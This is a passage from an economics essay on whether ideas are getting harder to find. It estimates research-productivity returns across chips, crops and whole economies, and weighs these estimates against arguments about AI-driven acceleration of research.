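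If λ is 1, β is the annual decline in research productivity divided by the annual growth of technology, and *r* is 1/β. For chips, β is 7/35, or 0.2, so *r* is 5. The table below gives the 2017 working paper's values of β, with the corresponding *r* added in the last column.

| Case | β | r |
|---|---|---|
| American economy | 3.4 | 0.29 |
| Moore's law | 0.2 | 5 |
| Corn, narrow / broad | 7.2 / 4.5 | 0.14 / 0.22 |
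| Soybeans, narrow / broad | 6.3 / 3.8 | 0.16 / 0.26 |
| Cotton, narrow / broad | 2.5 / −0.9 | 0.40 / undefined |
| Wheat, narrow / broad | 6.8 / 3.7 | 0.15 / 0.27 |
| Companies, by sales | 1.1 | 0.91 |
| Companies, by stock-market value | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Companies, by employment | 1.8 | 0.56 |
| Companies, by sales per employee | 1.1 | 0.91 |

The table leaves out medicine because progress there is a number of drugs or years of life, and β would depend on the unit.

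Chips have by far the highest *r*, even though their research productivity fell faster than that of the whole economy. It fell faster because research productivity falls as technology improves, and chips improved more than 20 times as fast as the economy. Each doubling of the transistor count reduced research productivity by only about 13 per cent. Bloom and colleagues think that demand for computing grew so fast that companies found it worthwhile to keep increasing their research. A transistor count is also a generous measure of progress. When the economists used total factor productivity in the semiconductor industry instead, β was about 0.3, which gives an *r* of roughly 3.

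For the American economy, the working paper's β is based on a slower decline than the 5.1 per cent reported above. The appendix gives a decline of 4.1 per cent and a β of 2.5, which implies that total factor productivity grew by about 1.64 per cent a year. Dividing 5.1 by 1.64 gives a β of 3.1 and an *r* of about 0.32, which means that doubling research effort raises technology by about 25 per cent in the long run.

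A shortcut that assumes balanced growth is to divide the growth rate of technology by the growth rate of research effort, which gives 1.64/4.3, or 0.38. This is higher than the result of the other calculation because it ignores the slowdown in total factor productivity, which that calculation attributes to ideas getting harder to find.

The choice of λ has little effect on *r*. Bloom and colleagues use 1, partly because their wage adjustment already allows for less talented recruits and partly because economists don't agree on a better value. If λ is 0.75, β falls to about 2.5, but *r* changes from 0.32 to 0.31. The choice of wage series has a larger effect, since the faster-growing wage in the appendix raises *r* to 0.4.

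### Other countries and other estimates

Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, applied the company-level method to Germany and China to find out whether the decline was specific to the United States, which had led the world in technology since the Second World War and might be returning to normal. Their German data come from a survey that includes many small and medium-sized businesses, and their Chinese data come from listed companies.

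| Measure of progress | Germany: effort, % a year | Germany: research productivity, % a year | China: effort, % a year | China: research productivity, % a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | +3.8 | −7.8 | +21.4 | −27.3 |
| Employment | +2.8 | −7.0 | +24.0 | −15.4 |
| Sales per employee | +1.5 | −2.4 | +21.0 | −23.1 |
| Sales of new products | +4.9 | −3.7 | – | – |
| Stock-market value | – | – | +21.2 | −29.3 |

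The average decline in German research productivity is 5.2 per cent a year, close to the figure for the American economy. However, on three of the four German measures, research productivity fell faster than effort rose, so the companies' growth slowed. On the sales measure, this slowdown accounts for about half of the decline in research productivity. Sales growth can slow for many reasons unrelated to research, so the German result is weaker evidence that ideas are getting harder to find than the 5.2 per cent average suggests.

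China's average decline of 23.8 per cent a year probably does not reflect a lasting trend. The share of listed companies that did any research rose from 40 to 91 per cent between the two decades, as the country moved from investment-led towards innovation-led growth. In the 2010s, research productivity fell by only 7.3 per cent a year, and Boeing and Hünermund warn against extrapolating the 23.8 per cent average.

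More recent American data fit the same pattern. In *The Anatomy of the U.S. Manufacturing Productivity Slowdown*, Lashkari and Pearce (2026) report that growth in manufacturing output per hour fell from about 3.5 per cent a year in 1987–2007 to almost nothing in 2010–2022. Research spending rose across companies and industries, so they attribute the slowdown to lower research productivity rather than less effort.

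In *Estimating Idea Production*, Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho re-estimate *r* for the American economy and get a median of about 0.25. The difference from 0.32 is small compared with the uncertainty about total factor productivity, which also includes any gains from moving workers and machines to better uses. If a quarter of the 1.64 per cent came from those gains, ideas would have raised productivity by 1.23 per cent a year, and *r* would be 0.24. Market power and missing pay data can also bias the calculation.

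### Guzey's objection to the unit of progress

Guzey and colleagues argue that the conclusion depends on how an idea is defined. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth. If an idea instead added a fixed number of transistors to a chip, research productivity would have risen about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014, because chips gained over a million times as many transistors a year in 2014 as in 1971. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short comment on Bloom and colleagues' working paper, agrees that ideas are getting harder to find by their definition but asks why it should be the benchmark.

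Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is a convenience and that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would in some ways be a more accurate title. The definition suits their purpose, since Romer's model predicts constant percentage growth from constant effort. It has little bearing on *r*, which compares transistor counts with effort and doesn't require counting ideas. With a β of 0.2, each doubling takes more work than the last but each additional transistor takes less, so the same history produces both the 18-fold fall and the 64,000-fold rise.

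The objection is more serious in medicine, where Bloom and colleagues switched from percentage growth to years of life saved because life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years per decade. Guzey and colleagues reply that American life expectancy rose about twice as fast before 1950 as after, and that each extra year probably takes more ideas than the last because the risk of death rises steeply with age. They calculate that medical research productivity fell 1.9-fold if progress means percentage growth in life expectancy, but rose 1.2-fold if life expectancy is the logarithm of the number of ideas.

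They also claim that choosing the unit to match past progress makes the result depend only on the number of researchers. This is true of chips, for which Bloom and colleagues assumed constant growth, but not of crops. Cotton and soybean yields grew at a similar rate to corn yields over the long run, but research productivity fell much less for cotton and soybeans than for corn.

Guzey and colleagues point out that crop yields also grew linearly, although Bloom and colleagues measured their growth in percentages. By the time a linearly growing yield has doubled, its percentage growth rate has halved, so using percentages can account for roughly a factor of two in the measured fall in research productivity. That would matter for wheat on the broad measure, but it would explain little of the fall for corn, which was at least 12-fold.

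### Whether the cases and the inputs are the right ones

Even accurate case studies may be weak evidence about research in general. An economist a century ago might have found that vacuum tubes were getting harder to improve, without being able to foresee the transistor. Bloom and colleagues chose fields with long and detailed records, which favours established technologies over new ones. Guzey and colleagues note that Bloom considers it obvious that individual fields slow down, and that the open question is whether enough new fields appear to compensate.

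Bloom and colleagues reply with evidence from the whole economy. If new products kept research productivity constant overall, the 23-fold increase in research effort should have produced much faster growth. They acknowledge that this argument would fail if all the additional researchers had gone into improving existing products, while the number inventing new kinds of product stayed the same and remained as productive as ever. They consider this unlikely because they know of no growth model in which a growing population would leave that number unchanged. Their reply relies on total factor productivity, which Guzey and colleagues reject as a measure of innovation.

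Another difficulty is matching research to the progress it produced. For agriculture as a whole, the appendix gives a β of 1.6 counting only American research and 2.7 counting global research, which correspond to *r* values of 0.63 and 0.37. Both estimates use the faster-growing wage, but they cover slightly different periods. The figures for individual crops required much guesswork. Bloom and colleagues had private seed spending by crop for only eight years between 1960 and 2001, and filled in the missing years. They had no direct figures for how companies divided crop-protection research among crops, so they averaged three related measures.

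In medicine, publications are a questionable measure of research effort. If scientists now split the same work into more papers, or if a larger share of trials is published, effort seems to rise and research productivity seems to fall even though neither has changed.

For chips, the main risk is that the records omit research by early companies that later disappeared, which would make the increase in effort look too large. Bloom and colleagues included forgotten firms such as Fairchild and National Semiconductor to reduce this bias. Discoveries from other fields, such as materials science, would normally raise measured research productivity, hiding part of the decline. They would exaggerate the decline only if chipmakers benefited more from outside discoveries in the 1970s than later, and Bloom and colleagues know of no evidence for that.

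## Whether harder ideas cancel out rising effort

Economists disagree much more about why research productivity has fallen than about whether it has. According to an OECD essay on the debate that Bloom and colleagues started, there is considerable consensus that constant research effort has not produced constant percentage gains. Some critics of AI forecasts argue that rising difficulty would offset the work of AI researchers, just as it offset the work of the people who joined science over the past century.

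The argument runs as follows:

1. Ideas get harder to find as a field progresses.
2. Research effort has grown enormously.
3. Growth has not sped up.
4. Further increases in effort will therefore not speed it up either.

The first three statements hold in most fields that economists have measured. The fourth does not follow from them, although it could be true for other reasons.

### The argument in writing on AI

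In *The Singularity is not coming* (2012), the AI researcher François Chollet argues that growing resources and growing difficulty cancel out, which leaves linear progress. He observes that the number of scientists has grown exponentially for centuries, yet physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. He concludes that a self-improving AI would stagnate unless people kept giving it exponentially more computing resources. He repeated the point in a later essay, which Crivello quotes and disputes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*. *How AI could slow scientific progress* describes a similar "production-progress paradox," in which scientists published 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900 while progress stayed constant or slowed.

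To support his claim, Chollet simulated a field with 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and a random amount of required effort. Researchers arrive one after another, and each picks the discoveries that bring the most impact for one career of effort. On average over 100 runs, the first researcher contributes 801 points of impact, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet calls this decline exponential, but if impact fell by the same factor each time, the third researcher would contribute only about 120 points. The running totals of 801, 1,111 and 1,357 lie close to a power law with a slope of just under 0.5. In a model of this kind, total impact grows roughly as the square root of total effort until researchers have collected about two-thirds of the available impact. The discoveries then run out because Chollet assumed a finite number of them.

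Chollet's model of a self-improving AI relies on the same assumption. Each discovery is worth less than the last by a constant factor, so the AI's total knowledge approaches a ceiling and it stops getting faster. He acknowledges that progress could still be exponential for a while if enough big discoveries remain.

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) makes a more careful case against the hypothesis that self-improving AI systems will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, for example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where people catch the easy fish first. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent, while growth in crop yields dropped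 by 15 per cent. Thorstad argues that advocates of an intelligence explosion have not produced the strong evidence their claim requires, though he does not claim that one is impossible.

A stronger version of the objection combines Thorstad's demand for evidence with the historical record. In fields as different as chips and corn, huge increases in research effort over several decades accompanied steady or slowing growth, so anyone who expects AI research to keep accelerating should explain what makes it different. The demand is reasonable, but the record supports it only if steady growth shows that the extra effort had little effect.

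### Three meanings of "harder"

People who say that ideas are getting harder to find may mean any of three things.

| Meaning of "harder" | In Jones's law | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Each further absolute gain takes more effort | β above 1 | True of the American economy and most crops, false of transistors |
| Each further percentage gain takes more effort | β above 0 | True in nearly every case that economists have measured |
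| Research productivity in Bloom's sense falls | Growth rate divided by effort falls | True in nearly every case that economists have measured |

Research productivity, as Bloom defines it, can fall even when each researcher produces as much as before. In the essay *Draft for comment*, Roots of Progress Institute founder Jason Crawford gives the example of a company whose sales double every year. In the first year, five salespeople each sell $1 million, and in the second, ten do. If "sales productivity" means the growth rate of sales divided by the number of salespeople, it has halved, although each person sells as much as before.

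Crowding can also reduce research productivity without making ideas harder to find. If λ is 0.5 and β is zero, quadrupling the workforce doubles the growth rate and so halves growth per researcher.

Thorstad's evidence mixes these meanings. He defines research productivity by the input needed for a fixed output, and his figures for medicine fit that definition. Drug approvals per billion dollars of research fell from over forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. His other main example, Moore's law, fits only if the fixed output is a doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, because each additional transistor took far less research in 2014 than in 1971.

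The distinction matters because Thorstad wants to rule out growth by several orders of magnitude. A thousandfold improvement takes a billion times as much cumulative effort if *r* is 1/3, but only about 316 times as much if *r* is 1.2. It takes four times as much if *r* is 5, the value that Bloom and colleagues' data imply for transistor counts. Research productivity falls in all three cases, so falling productivity alone can't show that such growth is implausible.

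Rising difficulty would cancel out further effort only if ideas got harder whenever effort rose, even when the technology had not improved. None of the evidence for the three meanings in the table shows this happening.

### What a tenfold increase in effort does

In Jones's law, how hard new ideas are to find depends on the level of technology. Extra researchers make ideas harder to find only by making progress, so the rising difficulty can't cancel out all of that progress.

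Suppose effort has grown by 4 per cent a year for a long time, then jumps tenfold and continues to grow at 4 per cent. If λ is 1, technology at first improves ten times as fast as before. Its growth then falls back towards the old rate. The last two columns compare technology with the level it would have reached without the jump.

| Years after the jump | Growth rate (old rate = 1) | Technology if r = 1/3 | Technology if r = 1.2 |
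|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 5.2 |
| 35 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 12 |
| Long run | 1 | 2.2 | 16 |

The growth rate, relative to its old value, follows the same path whether *r* is 1/3 or 1.2. A century later, growth would be back to normal in both cases, but technology would be about twice as good as it would otherwise have been if *r* is 1/3, and about 16 times as good if *r* is 1.2. Someone who looked only at growth might miss this and conclude that the extra effort had achieved nothing.

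Under Jones's law with λ = 1 and β = 3, an economy on a balanced growth path whose research effort grows 23-fold, as America's did between the 1930s and the early 21st century, improves its technology 2.8-fold. If effort had stayed at its starting level, technology would have improved only 1.6-fold, and its growth rate would have fallen from 1.4 to 0.35 per cent a year. The additional researchers prevented this slowdown, so it doesn't appear in actual growth rates.

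A forecaster who uses *r* should not make a separate deduction for harder ideas, because β is already part of *r*. In the example with an *r* of 1.2, technology becomes 16 times better even though ideas get harder. Reducing that figure to account for harder ideas would count the difficulty twice.

Tom Davidson, who modelled the automation of AI research at the foundation Open Philanthropy, allows for improvements getting harder to find in a rough calculation that Astral Codex Ten reproduces. If 20,000 good researchers double the efficiency of AI software every two years, a doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. Davidson assumes that a doubling will take 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years, by the time AI can do all the research, because people will already have found the easier improvements. With 100 million AI researchers, the next doubling would then take about a month.

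Anyone who objects that ideas will be harder to find by then would have to argue that difficulty will rise more than 100-fold. It would have to rise 5,000-fold to keep the doubling time at two years. The calculation also assumes that 100 million researchers can work in parallel without getting in one another's way, which is a separate weakness.

### Why effort and difficulty seem to balance

It may seem suspicious that difficulty rises just fast enough to offset growing effort in so many fields. The blogger Scott Alexander addressed this in his 2018 essay *Is Science Slowing Down?*, proposing that constant growth from exponentially rising inputs should be the null hypothesis, the result people expect unless they have evidence against it.

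Alexander supported this by calculating what would happen if progress rose in proportion to the number of researchers. *Draft for comment* quotes his result that the American economy would now grow by 50 per cent a year, rather than by about 2 per cent as in 1930. The average person who made $30,000 in 2000 would have made $50 million in 2018. He found the same pattern outside science. The world had two marathons in 1900 and has over 800 today, yet records have not fallen any faster.

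These examples are good evidence against Romer's assumption that β is zero, but they don't show that additional researchers have no effect. Alexander concluded that people had already found the easiest ideas, but he admitted that calling the pattern a null hypothesis did not explain it.

Difficulty rises to match effort because growth converges to a balanced rate, so a growth rate that departs from its balanced value moves back towards it. A skydiver's speed settles in a similar way, because air resistance increases with speed until it equals the skydiver's weight, so the match between the two forces is not a coincidence. A heavier skydiver of the same size still falls faster, and likewise a field whose effort grows faster makes faster progress, even though difficulty again rises to match.

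Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of advanced AI, considers in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) whether harder problems and more scientists might together produce constant progress. He finds it hard to see how anybody could coordinate that equilibrium. Under Jones's law, no coordination is needed, because progress itself changes how difficult the problems are.

The law doesn't explain why effort grew at a fairly steady rate. The balance also doesn't show how much research achieves, since corn and computer chips both fit it despite very different values of *r*. Alexander's null hypothesis also doesn't distinguish between two kinds of growth. Some of his examples, such as life expectancy, grow by steady amounts, and others grow by steady percentages. If effort grows exponentially, steady amounts imply logarithmic returns and steady percentages imply a power law.

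### Harder ideas and stagnation

Crawford argues that harder ideas do not imply stagnation, because growth in Jones's model stays steady as long as research effort keeps rising exponentially. Crawford points out in *It's far too early to call "peak ideas"* that ideas have been getting harder to find since the Stone Age. If nothing had offset this, progress would have been fastest then and slowed ever since, but it accelerated over the long run.

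In *Where I have landed on “ideas getting harder to find”* (2023), Crawford adds that people's ability to find ideas has generally grown faster than the difficulty of finding them, and that he sees no reason for this to change. This is less convincing because population growth supplied much of the increase in ability and, as Crawford notes, has slowed sharply.

Cold Takes' *Why it matters if ideas get harder to find* expects further stagnation by default and names population growth as one of the most likely ways to avoid it. This view is mostly compatible with Crawford's, although Crawford treats it as opposing. Harder ideas slow growth only when research effort stops rising fast enough to offset them, so the disagreement is largely about how fast effort will rise. Crawford suggests that AI systems could replace the missing human researchers, since developers could create them faster and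 more cheaply than societies can raise and educate people.

### Yudkowsky on reinvested intelligence

Yudkowsky asks whether an AI that improves its own thinking would gain enough to make the next improvement. He compares this to a nuclear reactor, in which the reaction grows only if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one new neutron. If the return is too low, he calls the result an "intelligence fizzle". The argument for a fizzle is that linear gains in performance take exponentially more computation, so a million copies of the mathematician John von Neumann would achieve only slightly more than one would.

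Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published a version of this argument based on computational complexity, the study of how much more computers can achieve with more resources. It assumes that a machine's rate of improvement is proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, in which case its intelligence would grow barely faster than linearly. This assumption is much more pessimistic than a β above zero. In chess, exponentially more computing power brings linear gains in rating, which appears to support the assumption, but a rating is itself a logarithmic kind of measure.

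Yudkowsky replies that the historical evidence does not follow one rule. Intel increased its research investment exponentially, but its chips improved at a higher exponential rate. Human evolution did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Yudkowsky therefore recommends modelling the causes of each trend instead of extending one trend to AI.

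Yudkowsky applied this to Moore's law after the futurist Ray Kurzweil suggested to him that chips might become harder to improve at the same rate as machines became better at improving them. Yudkowsky saw no reason why difficulty should suddenly rise just as AI systems took over the research. He argued that if researchers ran on computers, faster chips would make them think faster. On a naive calculation, successive doublings of chip speed would take 18 months, then 9, then 4.5, and speed would reach infinity after 36 months. He did not believe that figure but expected a large acceleration.

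The naive calculation leaves out rising difficulty. With a β of 0.2, as for transistor counts, the doublings take 18, 10.3 and 5.9 months, and the series ends after 42 months rather than the 36 in the naive calculation. With a β of 3, each doubling takes four times as long as the last, even though the researchers keep getting faster.

Yudkowsky claimed that any regular difficulty curve that prevented an intelligence explosion would also falsely imply that human engineers could not have improved computers exponentially. His claim would hold if the number of engineers had stayed constant. But the number grew, and with enough growth in effort, even a β of 3 allows exponential improvement. Moore's law therefore doesn't rule out a slowdown in other fields, although the low β for chips supports his conclusion about chips.

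### What would make the objection succeed

The objection would be right for practical purposes if λ were close to zero. Suppose λ is 0.05 and β is 0.15, so that *r* is still 1/3. If effort is growing at 4 per cent a year, a tenfold jump in effort raises technology's growth rate by only 12 per cent. After ten years, technology is less than 2 per cent better than it would have been, compared with 58 per cent if λ is 1. Technology still ends up 2.2 times better in the long run, but growth takes about 320 years to get halfway back to its old rate. Ideas barely get harder in this example, and extra effort achieves little because the researchers get in one another's way.

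Yudkowsky thinks human science scales "ludicrously poorly" with the number of scientists. His example is a 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people who discussed the game online and voted on their moves. The team played far better than its strongest individual members but lost. Yudkowsky later learned that Kasparov had been reading the team's discussions, which weakens the example.

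A low λ for humans might not apply to AI systems, which can copy skills from one another instead of spending years in training. They may also think faster, and Yudkowsky argues that extra time helps science more than extra people do. Windows on Theory's *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion* (2017) argues that simulating a larger and faster population of merely average humans would speed up discovery. But millions of similar AI copies might duplicate each other's work more than humans do, and there is no direct historical measurement of that effect.

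The objection would also succeed if β rose as technology approached a ceiling, as in Chollet's model. If a field had followed a line with a slope of 1.2 and β then rose from 0.83 to 3, the next tenfold gain would require cumulative effort to grow about 280-fold, instead of 6.8-fold on the old line. A straight line in past data can't rule out such a change. Yudkowsky calculates that physics would allow thinking at least a million times as fast as a human brain's, so the limit on speed is probably far away, but this doesn't show how much further algorithms can improve.

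Finally, research may need an input that nobody can increase quickly. Yudkowsky notes that astronomers who thought twice as fast would still be limited mostly by telescope time. But many laboratories shut down overnight while their staff sleep, which suggests that researchers are the scarcer input there. A *Summary* of Thorstad's paper lists such bottlenecks among his other reasons for doubt. For AI research, the most likely bottleneck is compute.

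Historical estimates of *r* are a poor guide to this risk, because Bloom and colleagues' measure of effort includes spending on equipment as well as people. When their measure rises tenfold, laboratories can buy ten times as much of both, whereas an AI workforce might increase labour tenfold and leave equipment unchanged. Astral Codex Ten reports that in Davidson's model, severe enough bottlenecks or poor enough returns to parallel work would prevent the rapid acceleration. According to its review, the values needed for this are hard to reconcile with ordinary economic data, though 100 million AI workers would be a very unusual workforce.

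## Rival explanations of falling research productivity

Economists can measure the decline in growth per researcher without knowing what caused it. Bloom and colleagues attribute all of it to harder ideas, and so to β. They are right only if θ, the constant in Jones's law, stayed constant, if their measure of effort reflects how much research people did, and if percentage growth is a sensible way to measure progress. Other economists dispute each of these conditions.

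Their objections matter for the slope, because anyone calculating β should first subtract any part of the decline that had another cause. The values for the American economy, 3.1 for β and 0.32 for *r*, are calculated as if harder ideas caused the whole yearly decline of 5.1 per cent. Both values would change if something else caused part of it.

| Points of the yearly decline with another cause | β | r |
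|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.1 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.9 | 0.53 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 1.5 |

Because *r* is 1/β, it rises slowly at first and then quickly as a rival explanation accounts for more of the decline. Explaining two-fifths of the decline raises *r* to about 0.5, and explaining four-fifths raises it to about 1.5. A forecaster can use a higher *r* only if the rival cause won't operate in the future.

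### More products to improve

The oldest rival explanation is the one that Jones's critics proposed, in which a larger population supports more products and so spreads researchers more thinly. In the models of Alwyn Young (1998) and Peter Howitt (1999), if *I* researchers work on *N* products, each product improves at the rate

growth rate of A = θ × I / N.

Suppose 1,000 researchers improve ten products by 2 per cent a year. The population and the research workforce then grow tenfold, and the bigger market makes it profitable for firms to launch 90 more products. Now 10,000 researchers improve 100 products, again by 2 per cent a year. Growth per researcher has fallen tenfold across the economy, but the 100 people working on each product achieve as much as before.

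Joonkyung Ha and Howitt (2007) argued that American experience since the 1950s fits this model better than Jones's. Growth in the number of researchers had slowed. In Jones's model, productivity growth should eventually slow too, but they found that it had not. This is a weak test, because the return to balanced growth can take decades.

Data on single products are stronger evidence, and they count against thin spreading as a complete explanation. The number of transistors on a chip is one property of one product, yet the 18-fold increase in research effort did not make it grow any faster. If spreading were the main reason for the economy's low *r*, single products should have a much higher *r*. Chips do, but corn, soybeans and wheat have values between 0.14 and 0.27, below the economy's 0.32.

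A defender of the theory could reply that even a single product has many properties, and that researchers may have shifted to ones that nobody measured. Plant breeders also work on resistance to pests, heat and drought, which may add little to the harvest in a good year. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review of the evidence in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, calculates how large such a shift would have to be. For corn research to be as productive as ever, the share aimed at higher yields would have to have fallen by 83 to 95 per cent. For chips, the share aimed at density would have to have fallen from 100 per cent in 1970 to about 5 per cent in 2015. Some shift of this kind probably happened, but it is unlikely to have been so large.

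Industry data are more mixed. The same review describes a 2019 working paper by Miyagawa and Ishikawa, who found that between 1996 and 2015 research productivity rose in some Japanese manufacturing industries and fell in others. The overall decline was not statistically significant. However, each industry makes many products, so industry figures cannot show whether researchers were spread more thinly across them or ideas became harder to find.

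If part of the decline comes from spreading research over more products, the slope for the whole economy understates what a concentrated effort would achieve. In Young's and Howitt's models, ten times as many researchers would improve each product ten times as fast for as long as the list of products stayed the same. The log-log graph for each product would then curve upward instead of becoming a straight line.

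### Less able researchers

Growth per researcher can also fall because the profession takes in less able people as it expands. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, estimate the size of this effect in the United States, where researchers rose from 0.6 per cent of the labour force in 1960 to 1.4 per cent in 2017. The growth of higher education accounts for all of that rise, since the share of workers with a degree went from about 10 to 37 per cent while the share of graduates who did research fell from 5.6 to 3.7 per cent.

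Ekerdt and Wu had no direct measure of ability for the whole period, so they inferred it from pay. Graduates' earnings became more unequal, as they should if colleges expand by admitting people who are less able than earlier students. They also used surveys that followed the same graduates for two or three years. Between 2013 and 2015, people who moved into or out of research earned about 6 per cent less than the researchers who stayed, which suggests that people on the margin of the profession are less able than its average member.

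In a fitted model where people first decide whether to go to college and then whether to do research, the ability of the average researcher fell by 49 per cent between 1960 and 2017. The number of researchers rose sixfold, but their total research ability rose only about threefold.

Bloom and colleagues divide research spending by graduates' pay partly to adjust for new researchers being less able, but Ekerdt and Wu show that an average wage can't do this. If the average researcher becomes half as able and therefore earns half as much, spending divided by the average wage still equals the number of researchers, so the result doesn't reflect the fall in ability. The adjustment would require dividing by the price of a fixed amount of research ability, which no wage statistic measures.

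With technology growing at 1.5 per cent a year, the correction reduces β from 1.72 to 0.93, which raises *r* from 0.58 to 1.08. Ekerdt and Wu call this part of the decline transitional, because it depends on researchers' share of the workforce and ends when that share stops rising. By contrast, when λ is below 1, the loss from crowding depends on the number of researchers, so it continues for as long as that number grows.

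These values of *r* are probably too high. They are based on the number of researchers growing by 2.6 per cent a year, but a sixfold increase over 57 years works out at 3.1 per cent. At 3.1 per cent, the correction lowers β from 2.1 to 1.3 and raises *r* from 0.48 to 0.76, which is still a large difference but leaves *r* below 1.

The estimate of ability is also open to doubt, because it attributes the entire increase in pay inequality among graduates to selection. Pay inequality also rose among workers without degrees, though by less. If part of the increase among graduates had the same cause, researchers' ability fell by less than 49 per cent. Ekerdt and Wu consider this unlikely to matter much, and they point out that their model agrees with an earlier study of graduates by Carneiro and Lee. That study concluded that the pay advantage of a degree would have been about 30 per cent higher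 if graduates' average ability had not declined between 1960 and 2000. Ekerdt and Wu's model gives 32 per cent.

In a 2026 appendix to the paper, Ekerdt and Wu add evidence that doesn't depend on pay. They grouped American inventors by the decade of their first patent and counted how often later patents cited their early work, adjusting for the year, the technology and the number of co-inventors.

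| Decade of first patent | Citations compared with inventors who started in the 1980s |
|---|---|
| 1990s | 13% fewer |
| 2000s | 29% fewer |
| 2010s | 42% fewer |

Test scores provide similar evidence. Scientists and engineers in an American survey that began in 1997 had lower and more varied scores on a military aptitude test than those in a survey that began in 1979. Other workers' scores did not change in this way.

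Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the patent figures could have another explanation. Later inventors may be just as able but have more to learn before they can do their best work.

### More to learn before contributing

One explanation is what the economist Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones of Jones's law) calls the burden of knowledge. Newcomers have to learn what earlier researchers discovered before they can add to it, and there is more to learn every year. They can study for longer, or specialise more narrowly and work in teams.

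Longer study alone explains very little of the 41-fold fall in research productivity. Someone who starts research at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses only an eighth of a career. Specialisation could have a much larger effect. If a project that one person could once do alone now needs five specialists, output per researcher falls fivefold even if the project achieves just as much.

In *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, Harrison (2024) summarises the evidence for such a burden. Researchers publish their first solo papers and make their greatest inventions later in life than they used to, although patent data are less clear about age. Fewer inventors now patent across several fields. Teams have grown, and papers list more references.

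Harrison checked the last two trends in AI research, using 5,186 papers from 12 long-established journals and conferences, the oldest from the early 1980s, and 1,422 well-cited preprints from 2012 onwards. The average numbers of authors and references per paper rose in both groups, but faster among the preprints.

The number of authors per paper and the length of reference lists measure difficulty only indirectly. Researchers may share authorship more often because universities expect more papers from each of them, and longer reference lists may only reflect stricter standards. But academic customs can't explain why teams of inventors on patents have also grown. One reader suspected that the number of AI papers had risen faster than the number of AI researchers, which would make ideas seem easier to find. Harrison conceded that the original wording was too strong and that the data add only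 a little to what other fields already suggest.

The AI data also mix newcomers with established authors, who may cite and collaborate more. Brendel and Schweitzer avoided this problem by studying only authors' first publications in mathematics and economics, and they found that teams had grown in both fields. Harrison estimates about an 80 per cent chance that AI would show the same trends if the data were limited to first publications.

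The burden of knowledge is one reason β might be above zero, so it isn't really a rival explanation to β. It grows as technology advances, so the *r* that economists estimate from past data already includes its effect. A forecaster would need to adjust *r* only if future researchers could acquire knowledge more easily than people do.

### Ideas that bring less growth

Bloom and colleagues go straight from research effort to growth, but there is a step in between, which one can make explicit:

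growth / effort = (ideas / effort) × (growth / ideas).

A fall in either factor on the right would look the same in their data. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by using 45 years of American firms' patents to count ideas. Patents per unit of research input rose. Firms that patented more also increased their output per worker faster, and this relationship stayed fairly steady. The growth that remained after allowing for patents declined.

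Suppose a firm whose patenting isn't growing used to raise output per worker by 2 per cent a year and now raises it by only 1 per cent. Average growth then falls even if research is as productive as ever and a given increase in patenting still brings the same benefit. Dividing growth by research effort would make this look like a fall in research productivity.

The Asterisk article *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may instead have become harder to sell. This explanation is consistent with the steady relationship between patents and growth only if the difficulty of selling ideas affects firms whether or not they patent more.

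One objection is that companies may have learned to file more patents for smaller advances. An earlier version of the paper, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025), partly addresses this, since it found little evidence of a decline in high-quality patenting common to all firms. The result is also compatible with Ekerdt and Wu's account of weaker inventors, because they adjusted for the year of each patent, which removes any improvement that all inventors shared.

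Even if patents are a good count of ideas, the findings do not support Romer's model, because the steady relationship is between growth in patenting and growth in productivity. A firm that wants the same percentage growth from research every year must therefore keep increasing its patenting, much as it would under Jones's law.

This explanation also cannot account for most of the decline. Slower growth contributed a factor of only 1.8 to the 41-fold fall in American research productivity. If the entire slowdown had causes unrelated to research, *r* would rise from 0.32 to 0.38.

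A broader version of the argument is that institutions waste research effort. Scientists may spend more time on grant applications, funders may choose safer projects, and regulators may delay the use of new technology. In Jones's law this would be a falling θ. Figures for growth and effort alone can't distinguish a falling θ from a positive β, because either one makes the same workforce achieve less.

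Institutional waste could explain the whole American decline only if institutions squandered about 98 per cent of the effort that would have been productive in the 1930s. If they squandered three-quarters of it, β would still be about 2 and *r* about a half. Waste also does not fit the case of chips well, since manufacturers had every reason to use their research budgets well and customers eagerly bought each new generation.

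### Constant amounts instead of constant percentages

Thomas Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, disputes the use of percentage growth as the measure of progress. He argues that total factor productivity rises by roughly constant amounts, so a straight line describes and predicts it better than an exponential curve. If so, percentage growth falls as technology improves, even if the yearly gain stays as large as before.

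The economist Brad DeLong, who questioned Bloom and colleagues' benchmark in his Equitable Growth comment, added that an innovation now does less for people's well-being because they are so much richer, and that this should surprise nobody.

The example below shows how large a decline the measure itself can produce. Technology starts at 100 and gains 2 units every year. The last two columns show research productivity, as Bloom defines it, as a fraction of its starting value.

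| Year | Technology | Growth rate | Research productivity, constant workforce | Research productivity, workforce grows 4% a year |
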